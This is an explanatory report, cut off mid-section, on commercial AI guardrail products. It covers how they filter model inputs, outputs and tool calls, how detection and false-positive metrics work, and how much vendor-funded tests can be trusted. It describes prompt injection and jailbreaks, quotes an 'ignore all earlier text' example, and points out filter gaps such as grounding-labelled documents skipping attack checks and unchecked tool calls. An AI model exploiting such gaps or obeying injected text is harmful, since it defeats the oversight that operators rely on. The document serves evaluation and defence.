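# Commercial AI guardrail products: the independent evidence on how well they work, and how a buyer can judge it

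## What guardrail products do and how their performance is measured

An AI guardrail product is software or a cloud service that inspects what goes into or comes out of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and allows, blocks, edits or logs it. A bank, hospital or government department buys the product or switches it on as an extra layer, separate from the training that model makers build into their models to make them refuse harmful requests.

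Buyers use guardrail products to stop leaks of personal data, breaches of the organisation's own rules, and harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. They also use them to stop prompt attacks, which are text written to make a model ignore its instructions. An attack that the user types is usually called a jailbreak, and one hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads is called indirect prompt injection.

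Researchers use "guardrail" more broadly than sellers do. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey of defences against jailbreaks, includes methods that operate inside the model while it produces an answer. Customers of a closed commercial model cannot see its internal workings, so the products sold to them mostly check the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

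### One request, step by step

A bank's chatbot might answer questions about accounts and make transfers. A customer might ask it what it costs to send money abroad and tell it to send $200 to a relative.

The customer's message first goes through the input check. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a document from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes this step in its own product. The service checks the message against all the rules the bank has configured, in parallel to save time. If the message triggers a rule, the customer receives a notice the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model.

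A product can also respond without blocking the whole message. Google's Model Armor can strip out sensitive text and pass on the rest, and it has an inspect-only mode that logs violations and lets everything through. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in that mode to learn how much the product would block. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, which the bank's application or the connecting service has to act on, so a fault in that connection can let through a message that was correctly flagged. Model Armor also keeps no history of the conversation, so it cannot use earlier messages to judge a later one.

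To answer the question about fees, the chatbot fetches the bank's price list and gives it to the model along with the message. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. It gives attackers a second way to reach the model, because the fetched documents can contain an indirect prompt injection. Model Armor can scan the text of PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, but not images inside them.

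In Amazon's product, the outcome depends on how the developer labels the document. A developer who wants to check answers against the price list marks it as a "grounding source". According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, all the other filters then skip that text, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the developer adds a second label. This gap matters little for a price list the bank wrote itself but a good deal for emails or files that customers upload, so a buyer should ask which label each source carries.

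The model now processes the message and the price list together. It may refuse the request without help from the guardrail product. If it has tools, which are functions that act on other computer systems, it may also propose a tool call, in this case a transfer with an amount and a recipient. A system that uses tools this way is called an agent.

A filter that covers only prompts and final answers never inspects the tool call. AWS acknowledges in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* that nothing then checks what the model sends to the tool before the tool runs. Its remedy is for the customer's developers to add code to the agent that checks the details of the call beforehand and the tool's result afterwards. This code can cancel the call or replace the result with a notice. In June 2026, AWS added a check at a gateway outside the agent's code,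 according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The gateway also controls which actions an agent has permission to take. This differs from content filtering, which could pass a transfer the customer had no right to make if nothing was wrong with its wording.

Microsoft's guardrails for its Foundry platform can check content at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview, the stage before full release. Microsoft warns that a guardrail assigned to an agent completely overrides the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail doesn't scan tool calls for violence, nothing in the model's own settings will make up for it, however strict they are.

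The output check comes last and inspects the answer before the customer reads it. The product can replace the answer with a prepared notice, mask an account number in it, or compare it with the price list. Many chatbots display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, which weakens the check. AWS notes that an irrelevant answer can reach the user in full before the service marks it as irrelevant.

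### How the detectors reach a decision

Each of these checks runs one or more detectors. The simplest is a list of forbidden words or patterns. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters that look for exact matches, such as profanities or competitors' names, and regular expressions, which describe patterns such as the format of an account number. Anyone can see why the product blocked something, but a paraphrase gets past an exact match.

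A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It scores the text, and the product blocks the text when the score passes a threshold. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

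Some classifiers are very small. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for prompt attacks, has 86 million parameters and takes in only 512 tokens at a time (a token is about four characters). *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, tested it on longer texts by cutting each text into overlapping pieces and using the highest score that any piece received. With that method, longer documents have more pieces and so more chances of a false alarm, which means results on short messages may not carry over to contracts or medical records.

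Other products use a language model as the judge. The model receives the text with written instructions on what to forbid and writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. ServiceNow's AprielGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, works this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the customer writes, so a bank can change its rules by editing that policy. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. ServiceNow's researchers evaluated it in a strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in a loose mode. A published score for such a product means little unless the tester states the mode.

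The ServiceNow paper also distinguishes harmful content from prompt attacks. A plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but isn't a prompt attack, while an instruction to ignore all earlier text and say hello is a prompt attack with a harmless aim. A detector trained to find one can miss the other, so a buyer needs separate results for each.

Personal-data detectors use both pattern matching and probability estimates. A pattern can find a card number, which has a fixed format, but the detector has to recognise a postal address from its wording and context. Amazon's filter can block the whole text or mask only the sensitive part. The list of data types a product detects is worth checking. Model Armor's basic setting covers six, including US social security and taxpayer numbers, and Google says the list is aimed mainly at the US. A European hospital would need the advanced setting,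 in which the customer chooses the data types.

A groundedness check tests whether the documents given to the model support its answer. Amazon's version scores each answer for grounding and for relevance to the question, and blocks it if either score is below the customer's minimum. AWS gives the example of a bank whose documents list a 23.99% charge for paying a credit card bill late. If a customer asks about the card's transaction charge and the chatbot answers 23.99%, the answer is relevant but ungrounded, because that figure is the late-payment charge. If a customer asks about a checking account and the chatbot correctly quotes the late-payment charge, the answer is grounded but irrelevant. The check compares the answer only with the source, so an answer from an out-of-date price list will pass.

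Custom topic rules block content that is unacceptable to one organisation but acceptable elsewhere. A bank might describe investment advice as a denied topic, and the product then blocks questions and answers that it classifies as matching the description. With Azure's custom categories, the customer supplies a definition and examples of what does and does not belong, and the service trains a detector on them. How well the rules work depends heavily on how well the customer wrote the definition, which no public test can measure.

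### Cloud filters and specialist products

Amazon, Microsoft and Google include their guardrail products in cloud platforms where many organisations already run their models. Some of these products are tied more closely to their platform than others. Amazon's filters can check text without calling a model on its service, and Google's Model Armor can protect applications in other companies' clouds. Microsoft's agent guardrails apply only to agents that developers build in its Foundry Agent Service.

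Specialist products sit between an organisation's applications and the models they use. The security company Check Point says one of these products, Lakera, covers inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and data from outside tool servers. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a market list last updated on 20 November 2026, includes 17 products of both sorts, five of them wholly or partly open source.

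Few of the best-known guardrail specialists are still independent. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, counted eight security vendors that had each bought an AI security start-up in the 18 months to autumn 2025, for more than $2.0 billion in total. Check Point bought Lakera for about $300 million, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million.

Companies kept buying AI security specialists in 2026. In August, Fortinet acquired Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026), and Anaconda, a software company outside the security industry, acquired Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI, which filters prompts and outputs, and Dreadnode, which runs simulated attacks,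 for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). In December, F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity, whose software checks each action an agent takes and can block the action or shut the agent down (Deutscher, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, 2026). Security companies have now bought, or agreed to buy, at least a dozen specialists since 2024, though not all of them make filters.

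Old test results may be out of date for a buyer, because a score describes one version of a product on one date. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails. The developers of LLM Guard, an open-source product, stopped maintaining it in July 2026. A product can also change without being renamed. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing.

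### The measures, on one worked example

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 messages, and human reviewers label 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. The tester runs them all through a guardrail product, which blocks 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the harmless ones. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
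| Harmless messages | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the product blocks. A product that blocks 80 out of 100 harmful messages has a detection rate of 80%. Research papers usually call this rate recall.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the product wrongly blocks, an error called over-blocking. A product that blocks 45 out of 900 harmless messages has a false positive rate of 5%. When the model rather than the product refuses a legitimate request, the error is called over-refusal.

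Precision is the share of blocked messages that were harmful, which in this example is 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the blocked messages were legitimate requests, even with a false positive rate of only 5%, because the test set has nine times as many harmless messages as harmful ones. Harmful messages usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic, so precision there would be even lower.

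F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

In this example, F1 is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44, or about 71%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a product cannot get a high F1 by blocking everything. F1 leaves out the 855 harmless messages that the product correctly let through.

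Some sellers quote accuracy, the share of all messages that the product handled correctly, which is 93.5% in the example. A product that blocked nothing would score 90% on the same messages, so accuracy is close to useless when harmful messages are rare.

All of these numbers change with the threshold, the score above which the product blocks a message. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. The next table shows results for the same product on the same 1,000 messages at three thresholds.

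| Threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 51% |
| Middle | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 71% |
| High | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 71% |

A seller could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% even though no single setting achieves both, so a buyer needs both figures from the same run. F1 is 71% at both the middle and the high threshold, but the high threshold lets through twice as many harmful messages and blocks a fifth as many harmless ones. F1 therefore can't settle the choice between them, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is for the organisation.

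In the cloud products the customer usually picks a named setting instead of a number, but the same name can mean opposite things in different products. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting, which blocks anything the classifier rates as harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In Google's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient of the three levels and flags only near-certain violations. Azure's "High" is also the most lenient setting and flags only the most severe content, although Microsoft labels it "most restrictive". Azure's levels also grade how severe the content is, while Amazon's and Google's grade how confident the classifier is. A buyer who reads that someone tested a product "on High" should find out what the setting did, and should confirm the direction on their own system with a few test messages.

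Even when the setting is known, a score applies only to the messages it was measured on. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety says there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" for the service, because performance depends on the customer's use and data.

For prompt attacks, testers often report a bypass rate, the share of attacks that get past the product. If a product catches 80% of a fixed list of attacks, its bypass rate is 20%. In adaptive testing, the tester changes the attacks in response to what the product blocks, as a real adversary would, and the bypass rate can be much higher. Testers measure delay separately, as p50 and p95 latency. Half of requests take no longer than the p50, and 95% take no longer than the p95.

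### The filter's score and the system's score

A model may still refuse a harmful message that gets past the guardrail, so Wang and colleagues use two measures. The Pass Guardrail Rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail wrongly treats as safe. The Attack Success Rate is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and draw a harmful response from the model.

In the worked example at the middle threshold, the filter misses 20 of the 100 harmful messages. If the model refuses 15 of those and answers five, the filter's miss rate is 20% and the whole system's failure rate is 5%. A seller who reports only the 5% figure is crediting the filter with the model's refusals, and a customer who uses the same filter with a model that refuses less often will get a worse result.

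The filter's own score can also overstate how much the filter helps. Suppose the model would have answered 15 of the 100 harmful messages without a filter, and adding the filter reduces that to five. The filter blocked 80 messages, but the model would have refused 70 of those anyway, so the filter prevented ten harmful answers. To measure what a filter adds, a tester has to run the system with and without it.

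The same applies to legitimate requests, which both the filter and the model can wrongly refuse. If the filter blocks 45 of the 900 harmless messages and the model refuses another 18, the system rejects 63 messages, or 7%, while a report on the filter alone would put the figure at 5%. The customer sees a refusal in either case, so the bank needs a log of which component refused each message to decide whether to adjust the product's threshold or change the model.

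## Who ran the test, and who paid for it

Whoever tests a guardrail product picks the messages, decides which are harmful, and chooses the product's settings. These choices affect both the detection rate and the false positive rate, even when both come from the same run. Much of the published evidence on guardrail products comes from companies that sell them or from laboratories that those companies pay. A buyer can still use these results, but needs to know which choices the seller controlled.

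A test is strictly independent if the people who designed, funded and ran it neither sell a guardrail product nor take money from a company that does. A competitor-run test is run by a company that sells one of the tested products or a rival to them. Many tests fall in between, such as those a laboratory runs for a seller, and sellers advertise these as "independent" too.

### Five questions about any test

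1. Who designed and ran the test? The designer decides what the score rewards. A company with a very strict product could choose a measure that penalises missed attacks heavily and wrongly blocked messages lightly.
2. Who paid for it? The buyer should also look for payments beyond the test itself, such as fees for using the result in advertising, or other work that the same laboratory does for the seller.
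3. Who chose and labelled the messages? A company that trained its detector on one kind of attack will do well on a test set full of similar attacks, without anyone having cheated.
4. Who set up the products? A seller knows its own product well and may leave a rival's on a setting that the rival would never recommend.
5. Who could stop publication? If a company orders four tests and publishes only the best result, that result is genuine but the picture is misleading.

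If the publisher leaves one of these questions open, the safe assumption is that the seller made the choice.

### SecureIQLab's comparison of 18 products

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, tests security products for businesses. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for comparing guardrail products from many sellers. The plan follows the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. Those rules require a laboratory to announce a public test in advance and to disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest.

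SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Check Point's Lakera, F5's guardrails, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Google's Model Armor. It did not include Amazon's or Microsoft's guardrails, so a bank that runs its models on either company's cloud would learn nothing about the filter it could switch on there. SecureIQLab also left out standalone firewalls for agents, although one scenario covers unsafe actions that a manipulated model tries to trigger.

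The plan has 24 attack scenarios: eight for the model's input, 13 for its output, and three for the documents it retrieves. Many cover familiar problems such as prompt attacks, leaks of personal data and toxic answers. Others test functions beyond text filtering, such as limiting how many requests a user can send and keeping one user's data out of another's session. A low total could therefore reflect missing functions rather than poor detection, so a buyer who wants only a content filter should look at the results for each scenario.

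Eight further scenarios test for false positives, and SecureIQLab chose difficult ones. The harmless messages include:

- security training material that mentions prompt attacks;
- malicious text that an analyst has quoted in order to study it;
- invoice and order numbers that look like passwords;
- 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards;
- personnel policies that discuss harassment or violence;
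- long contracts that a user wants summarised.

One of the other two scenarios uses requests to explain a computer command, and the other uses legitimate messages in several languages or scripts. A bank or hospital handles plenty of text like this, so it would learn more from the results than from a test on small talk. The published plan describes each scenario only briefly, but SecureIQLab gives further details on request.

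Each product runs on its seller's recommended default configuration, with every relevant protection switched on and no custom tuning. This keeps the laboratory from configuring one product more carefully than another, and it resembles what many customers do. The products still aren't compared on equal terms, because some sellers' defaults are stricter than others'.

Before publication, sellers confirm that SecureIQLab has configured their product correctly, see their preliminary results, and then have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. The laboratory may retest a product if it finds a configuration error, and it makes the final decision on scores.

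### How the scoring works

SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without a useful log, 25% for one that it logs but doesn't block, and 0% for one that it neither blocks nor logs. The next table applies this scale to three invented products that each face 100 equally weighted attacks.

| | Blocked and logged | Blocked, not logged | Logged only | Missed unseen | Score | Attacks let through |
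|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Product B | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 30 |
| Product C | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 | 70% | 7 |

Product A scores 70 points, 60 for the attacks it blocks and 10 for logging the rest (40 × 0.25). Product B gets the same score by blocking ten more attacks and missing the others completely. Product C stops nearly everything but leaves no useful record, and its score of 69.75% also rounds to 70%.

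If a single reply can do the damage, as when a chatbot reveals another customer's balance, Product C is by far the safest. If staff can review the logs and reverse the harm, Product A may be worth considering. A bank that has to explain incidents to a supervisor would struggle with Product C, even if there were few incidents. The total doesn't show which product suits a particular buyer, so the buyer should ask for the four counts behind it.

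SecureIQLab also weights its scores by risk and by relevance to businesses, but does not list the weights in the plan. The four-step scale applies only to attacks, and the plan has no rule for how a wrongly blocked message affects the security score. A buyer should therefore ask for the false positive results separately.

### Who pays SecureIQLab, and who can withdraw

SecureIQLab describes the comparison as "non-commissioned" and says it paid for the test itself. That removes the most obvious source of pressure, but the laboratory still earns money from the companies it tests. Sellers can buy the right to use their results in marketing, and a seller with a poor score has little reason to do so. On its website, SecureIQLab offers "brand development through custom individual or comparative testing" and awards badges for sellers to use in their advertising. The four badges are Leader, Contender,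 Visionary and Upcomer, so even the lowest has a positive name.

SecureIQLab says in its plan that it has no known conflicts of interest in how it selected vendors. That statement covers only selection, and a laboratory can choose vendors fairly while still depending on some of them for income. F5, whose product is among the 18, hired SecureIQLab for a separate test in early 2026. This doesn't show that the laboratory adjusts scores, but it does mean that the comparison is not strictly independent.

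Sellers can also ask to withdraw a product until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary results. SecureIQLab accepts a request only if the product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if the laboratory decides that publishing the result wouldn't serve the public interest. The last condition gives it a lot of discretion. A product withdrawn before its configuration is complete is labelled "Participant, not tested", and one withdrawn after testing is labelled "Tested, not published".

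The second label doesn't prove that a product did badly, but a buyer who sees it should ask the seller for the unpublished result and the reason for withdrawing. The buyer should also be careful with any average of the published results, since the withdrawn products may be the weakest.

Testing was due to begin on 18 May 2026. The public listing from the industry body AMTSO, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives the publication date as 20 July. SecureIQLab said in its publicity that it was aiming for Black Hat USA, a security conference held in August. No results from the comparison appear to have become public by early December 2026. A buyer who has shortlisted one of the 18 products should ask both the seller and the laboratory whether a result exists.

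### One commissioned test, quoted in four places

The SecureIQLab result buyers are most likely to see comes from the other test, for which F5 engaged the laboratory to assess only F5 AI Guardrails. F5 says it had no part in the design or the testing. According to F5 (2026), the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks in ten categories, a score of 98.36%.

F5 gives no false positive rate with this score. All 19,679 items were attacks, so a product that blocked every message would have scored 100%. A hospital couldn't tell from the score whether its staff could still ask ordinary questions about drug doses.

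F5 says the number of attacks gives "statistical confidence in the results". That number does make random error small, at roughly 0.2 percentage points either way if the attacks were independent of one another, but the choice of attacks matters far more. In the same announcement, F5 describes a second SecureIQLab test, in which its guardrails worked together with its web application firewall, a product that filters ordinary web traffic. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for the guardrails in the larger test. The share that got through was about seven times as high, although the laboratory and the seller were the same.

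The second test is useful in one way, because it shows how much the guardrails added to F5's firewall. Protection against attacks on language models was 19% with the firewall alone and 97% once F5 added the guardrails. A customer who wants to know what the guardrails add to a model that already refuses many harmful requests would need a different baseline.

The 98.36% score appears in several places besides F5's own announcements. The reseller Carahsoft offers F5's *AI Guardrails Security Efficacy Validation Report* as "independent testing". The analyst firm KuppingerCole uses the score as the applied example in *Beyond Benchmarks*, its paper on how to evaluate guardrails, although the firm also tells buyers to require false positive rates and repeated testing. F5 advertises the test in its web version of a paper by another laboratory, NSS Labs. All of these sources refer to the same test,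 so a buyer should trace any impressive number back to its source before counting it as confirmation.

### NSS Labs and the companies that helped it

NSS Labs, also in Austin, published a method for testing what it calls AI Protection Systems in April 2026. NSS Labs uses the term for guardrail products. According to NSS Labs (2026), the method covers eight areas:

- resistance to prompt injection;
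- prevention of data leaks;
- resilience of the system;
- accuracy in enforcing policies;
- security of agents and their tools;
- logging and auditing;
- speed and capacity;
- operation with different models.

The laboratory plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations and says sellers won't have "full visibility into test cases in advance". This makes it harder for a seller to tune a product to the test. Sellers may still see some of the test cases beforehand, so when the results arrive, a buyer should ask how much they saw.

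NSS Labs also fits each test to the features the seller has publicly documented, and it doesn't intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialist products, but it makes totals hard to compare. Suppose one product covers four areas and blocks 95% of attacks in them, while another covers all eight and blocks 90%. The narrower product scores higher even though it does nothing in the other four areas. A buyer can compare the two fairly only in the areas both cover, and then has to decide how much the gaps matter.

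Keysight, which makes equipment for testing networks, is the project's lead partner and, according to NSS Labs (2026), supports both the development and the running of the test. This gives the laboratory technical help from a testing company, but buyers should still ask whether any of Keysight's customers sell guardrail products.

Sellers contributed more directly to the project's groundwork. In March 2026 NSS Labs published two white papers on AI security. F5 announced that it had contributed to the first, as had AWS and Microsoft, and all three companies sell guardrail products. The second appears on F5's website as F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*. Two NSS Labs employees wrote it, and its listed contributors are two people from F5, two from AWS and one from Microsoft.

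The paper sets out seven areas that buyers should examine, and each closely matches one of the eight in the laboratory's test method. Sellers therefore helped to describe what a good product looks like before the laboratory settled how to measure one. F5's *Setting the standard* defends the arrangement on the grounds that the three contributors work with many large customers and see failures that most other sellers never encounter. That is a reasonable argument for consulting them, but a framework shaped by large sellers may still favour the features those sellers already have.

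Much of the advice is nevertheless demanding. The white papers advise buyers to expect measured accuracy, a description of the test method and its limits, disclosure of the trade-off with false positives, and evidence that a product performs under realistic load. They treat a seller's reluctance to allow testing as a sign of immaturity. By this standard, the score that F5 advertises twice in the middle of the text is incomplete, since the company doesn't publish a false positive rate beside it. The white papers are advice on testing rather than test results. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reported that the first paper argues many business AI systems fail basic tests of their guardrails, but a buyer can't learn from that claim which products failed.

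NSS Labs does not appear to have published results for any guardrail product by early December 2026, but it has published results for other security products. In *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), a report on a service that protects staff when they use the internet, NSS Labs gives the exact version it tested and says it used the recommended or default configuration. It also reports that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples. The full report is free to download. The service's 98.85% score is not evidence about AI guardrails, but the same details would make a guardrail score much easier to judge.

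### When a seller tests its rivals

The laboratories' comparisons are still unpublished, but buyers can find several by sellers. GuardionAI sells ModernGuard and ranks it first in its own *Agent Security Benchmark*, with an F1 score of 86.33% for detecting prompt attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield scores 42.98%, Google's Model Armor 18.72% and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails 10.83%.

The ranking looks different once the false positive rates are included. GuardionAI's product wrongly blocked 16.3% of harmless items in this test, while Amazon's wrongly blocked 0.3%. With so few false alarms, Amazon's F1 of 10.83% implies that its product caught only about 6% of attacks. GuardionAI therefore compared its own product with one that blocked almost nothing.

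F1 also depends on the share of test items that are attacks. If half were attacks, GuardionAI's figures imply that its product caught about 88% of them. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages, only 50 of them attacks, and both products keep the same detection and false positive rates.

| | Attacks blocked (of 50) | Harmless messages blocked (of 9,950) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | 44 | 1,622 | 5% |
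| Amazon | 3 | 30 | 7% |

Amazon's product now has the higher F1, although neither detector has changed. Few banks would want either result, since one product would turn away more than 1,600 legitimate messages and the other would let 47 attacks through. The ranking depends partly on GuardionAI's choice of test set and measure, so a buyer should recalculate it for their own traffic.

The scores may also be out of date. The same page ranks language models released in 2025, such as Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cloud providers have had time to update their filters since then.

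Beijing Caizhi Tech, a Chinese company, ran a similar comparison that included its own product, DKnownAI Guard. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it against Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and Lakera Guard. The test covered threats to an agent, such as hidden instructions and misuse of tools, and requests for harmful content, such as hate speech. Labels assigned by people served as the correct answers.

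DKnownAI Guard came first here, with a detection rate of 96.5%. It also had the highest true negative rate (the share of harmless items that a product correctly lets through), at 90.4%, compared with 89.8% for Amazon's product. On a set of 500 harmless messages, the seller's lead of 0.6 percentage points would be three messages, and a few disputed labels could reverse it.

### One product, two false positive rates

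Amazon's false positive rate is 0.3% in GuardionAI's test and about 10% in the DKnownAI comparison, and both figures could be correct.

The choice of harmless test messages alone could produce the gap. Suppose a product, on a single setting, wrongly blocks 0.3% of everyday messages and 20% of harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as a question from a security trainer. Its false positive rate would be 0.3% in a test with only everyday messages and just over 10% in a test with equal numbers of both.

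The difference could also come from settings, since the two testers may have set Amazon's filters to different levels of strictness or switched on different filters. GuardionAI's ranking covers prompt attacks, while Li and colleagues also included harmful content. Each extra filter gives the product another chance to block something harmless.

A mistake in the connection could have a similar effect. If a tester accidentally labelled the messages only as a grounding source, Amazon's other filters would skip them, and the test would record almost no false positives and almost no detections. There is no evidence that GuardionAI made this mistake, but very low rates of both are a reason to ask for the configuration.

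The results also depend on how each tester labels messages. If one tester treats a blunt question about how a scam works as harmless and another treats it as an attack, blocking it counts as an error in the first test and a success in the second. A buyer who wants to use either figure should ask for a sample of the harmless messages, a list of the active filters and the setting of each. Without these, neither 0.3% nor 10% is a good forecast for the buyer's own system.

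### What equal false positive rates repair

Gate AI, another company with a comparison of its own, addresses part of this problem by matching the products' false positive rates, which means adjusting each product until it wrongly blocks the same share of harmless messages and then comparing how many attacks each one catches. If every product blocks 1% of the harmless messages, no seller can win by blocking more of everything. GuardionAI's comparison would be far more informative if its own product and Amazon's had both run at 1%, or both at 5%.

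Even when products are compared at the same false positive rate, a company running the test gives its own product an advantage if it picks attacks like the ones it trained the product on. The false positive rates are equal only on the tester's harmless messages, and may be very different on letters from a hospital's patients. The ranking can also change at a different false positive rate, because one detector may be better when false alarms must be very rare and another when the customer can tolerate more of them.

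Matching false positive rates exactly may be impossible for some cloud products. A product that returns a numerical score can be set to almost any false positive rate, but one with three named settings offers only three rates. The tester then has to choose a setting that roughly matches, and that choice can favour one side. Matching makes the comparison fairer than a ranking by F1 alone, but Gate AI, a competitor, still runs the test and decides which products to include and whether to publish.

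### A public benchmark in a seller's hands

When outsiders design a benchmark, the seller doesn't choose the data. *GuardBench* (2024), by Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 safety datasets with software that lets anyone run the same evaluation. The researchers also added prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, which matter to buyers whose customers write in those languages. Their comparison covered downloadable models rather than the large cloud services, so it doesn't fill the gap SecureIQLab left for Amazon and Microsoft.

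IBM has used GuardBench results to promote its Granite Guardian models, which detect harmful prompts and answers. These results are better evidence than a score on a private IBM test set would be, because IBM didn't select the datasets and a bank with technical staff can download the models and repeat the evaluation.

The drawback is that developers can see the data too. A company may unintentionally train a model on the benchmark's messages, or on others copied from the same public sources, and the model will then do better on the benchmark than on new messages. A seller is also more likely to advertise a good result than a bad one. A buyer can check for both problems by testing whether the model scores much lower on a few hundred recent messages that have never been public.

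### Ranking the evidence

The evidence below is ordered from strongest to weakest, mainly by how much control the seller had over the test. A test's age can change the order, because a recent test by a rival may be better evidence about a product than an independent test of a version that no longer exists.

1. The buyer's own test, on messages from its own organisation that the seller hasn't seen. The buyer chooses the data, the labels and the settings, and nobody else can suppress the result. The seller's engineers may help with installation but shouldn't adjust the product after seeing the test messages.
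2. A published test by a university or public body with no financial link to a seller. Academic measurements of Lakera Guard can belong here. The buyer still needs to check who employs and funds the researchers, and which version they tested.
3. A comparison that a laboratory pays for itself, with default settings and limits on withdrawal. SecureIQLab's comparison would belong here, with a deduction for its income from sellers. NSS Labs' would too, if it turns out that sellers aren't paying for it.
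4. A seller's result on a public benchmark that outsiders designed, such as IBM's on GuardBench. It ranks above a commissioned test when the buyer can repeat it. If the product isn't available for others to test, it drops below.
5. A test that a seller commissions from a laboratory, such as F5's. The laboratory's staff may be careful and honest, but the seller chose to order the test and decided how to present the result. Without a false positive rate, it can't support a purchase.
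6. A competitor-run comparison, such as those by GuardionAI, Beijing Caizhi Tech and Gate AI. The study of cloud guardrails by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also belongs here because its parent sells a rival product. Results that embarrass the tester deserve more weight than the rest, so GuardionAI's 16.3% false positive rate for its own product is more believable than its first place.
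7. A seller's figure for its own product with no published method. It gives the buyer a claim to test, as do certificates that don't measure detection at all.

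## How well moderation products detect harmful content

Researchers at universities and public bodies have published three tests of commercial filters for harmful content. One covers hate speech in English, and the other two cover a wider range of harms in languages spoken in South-East Asia. Each test scores the filter without a model behind it.

### Five services on English hate speech

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared five services that websites use to screen comments and posts: OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API, Amazon Comprehend, and Perspective API from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. The researchers, who work at German universities and research institutes, sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main comparison twice, with consistent results.

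The messages came from four public datasets that mix hateful and harmless examples. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or irony, without slurs. For example, one ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

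In the table, the first figure is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% / 8% | 80% / 44% | 75% / 13% | 48% / 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% / 58% | 96% / 77% | 78% / 50% | 65% / 39% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74% / 17% | 91% / 41% | 47% / 9% | 46% or 67% / 6% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 72% / 20% | 90% / 61% | 58% / 32% | 36% / 16% |
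| Perspective API | 79% / 3% | 79% / 42% | 45% / 22% | 25% / 1% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen result has two values because the published figures disagree. The paper's error rates give a detection rate of 67%, but the accuracy and F1 score in the same row are consistent with a rate of about 46%.

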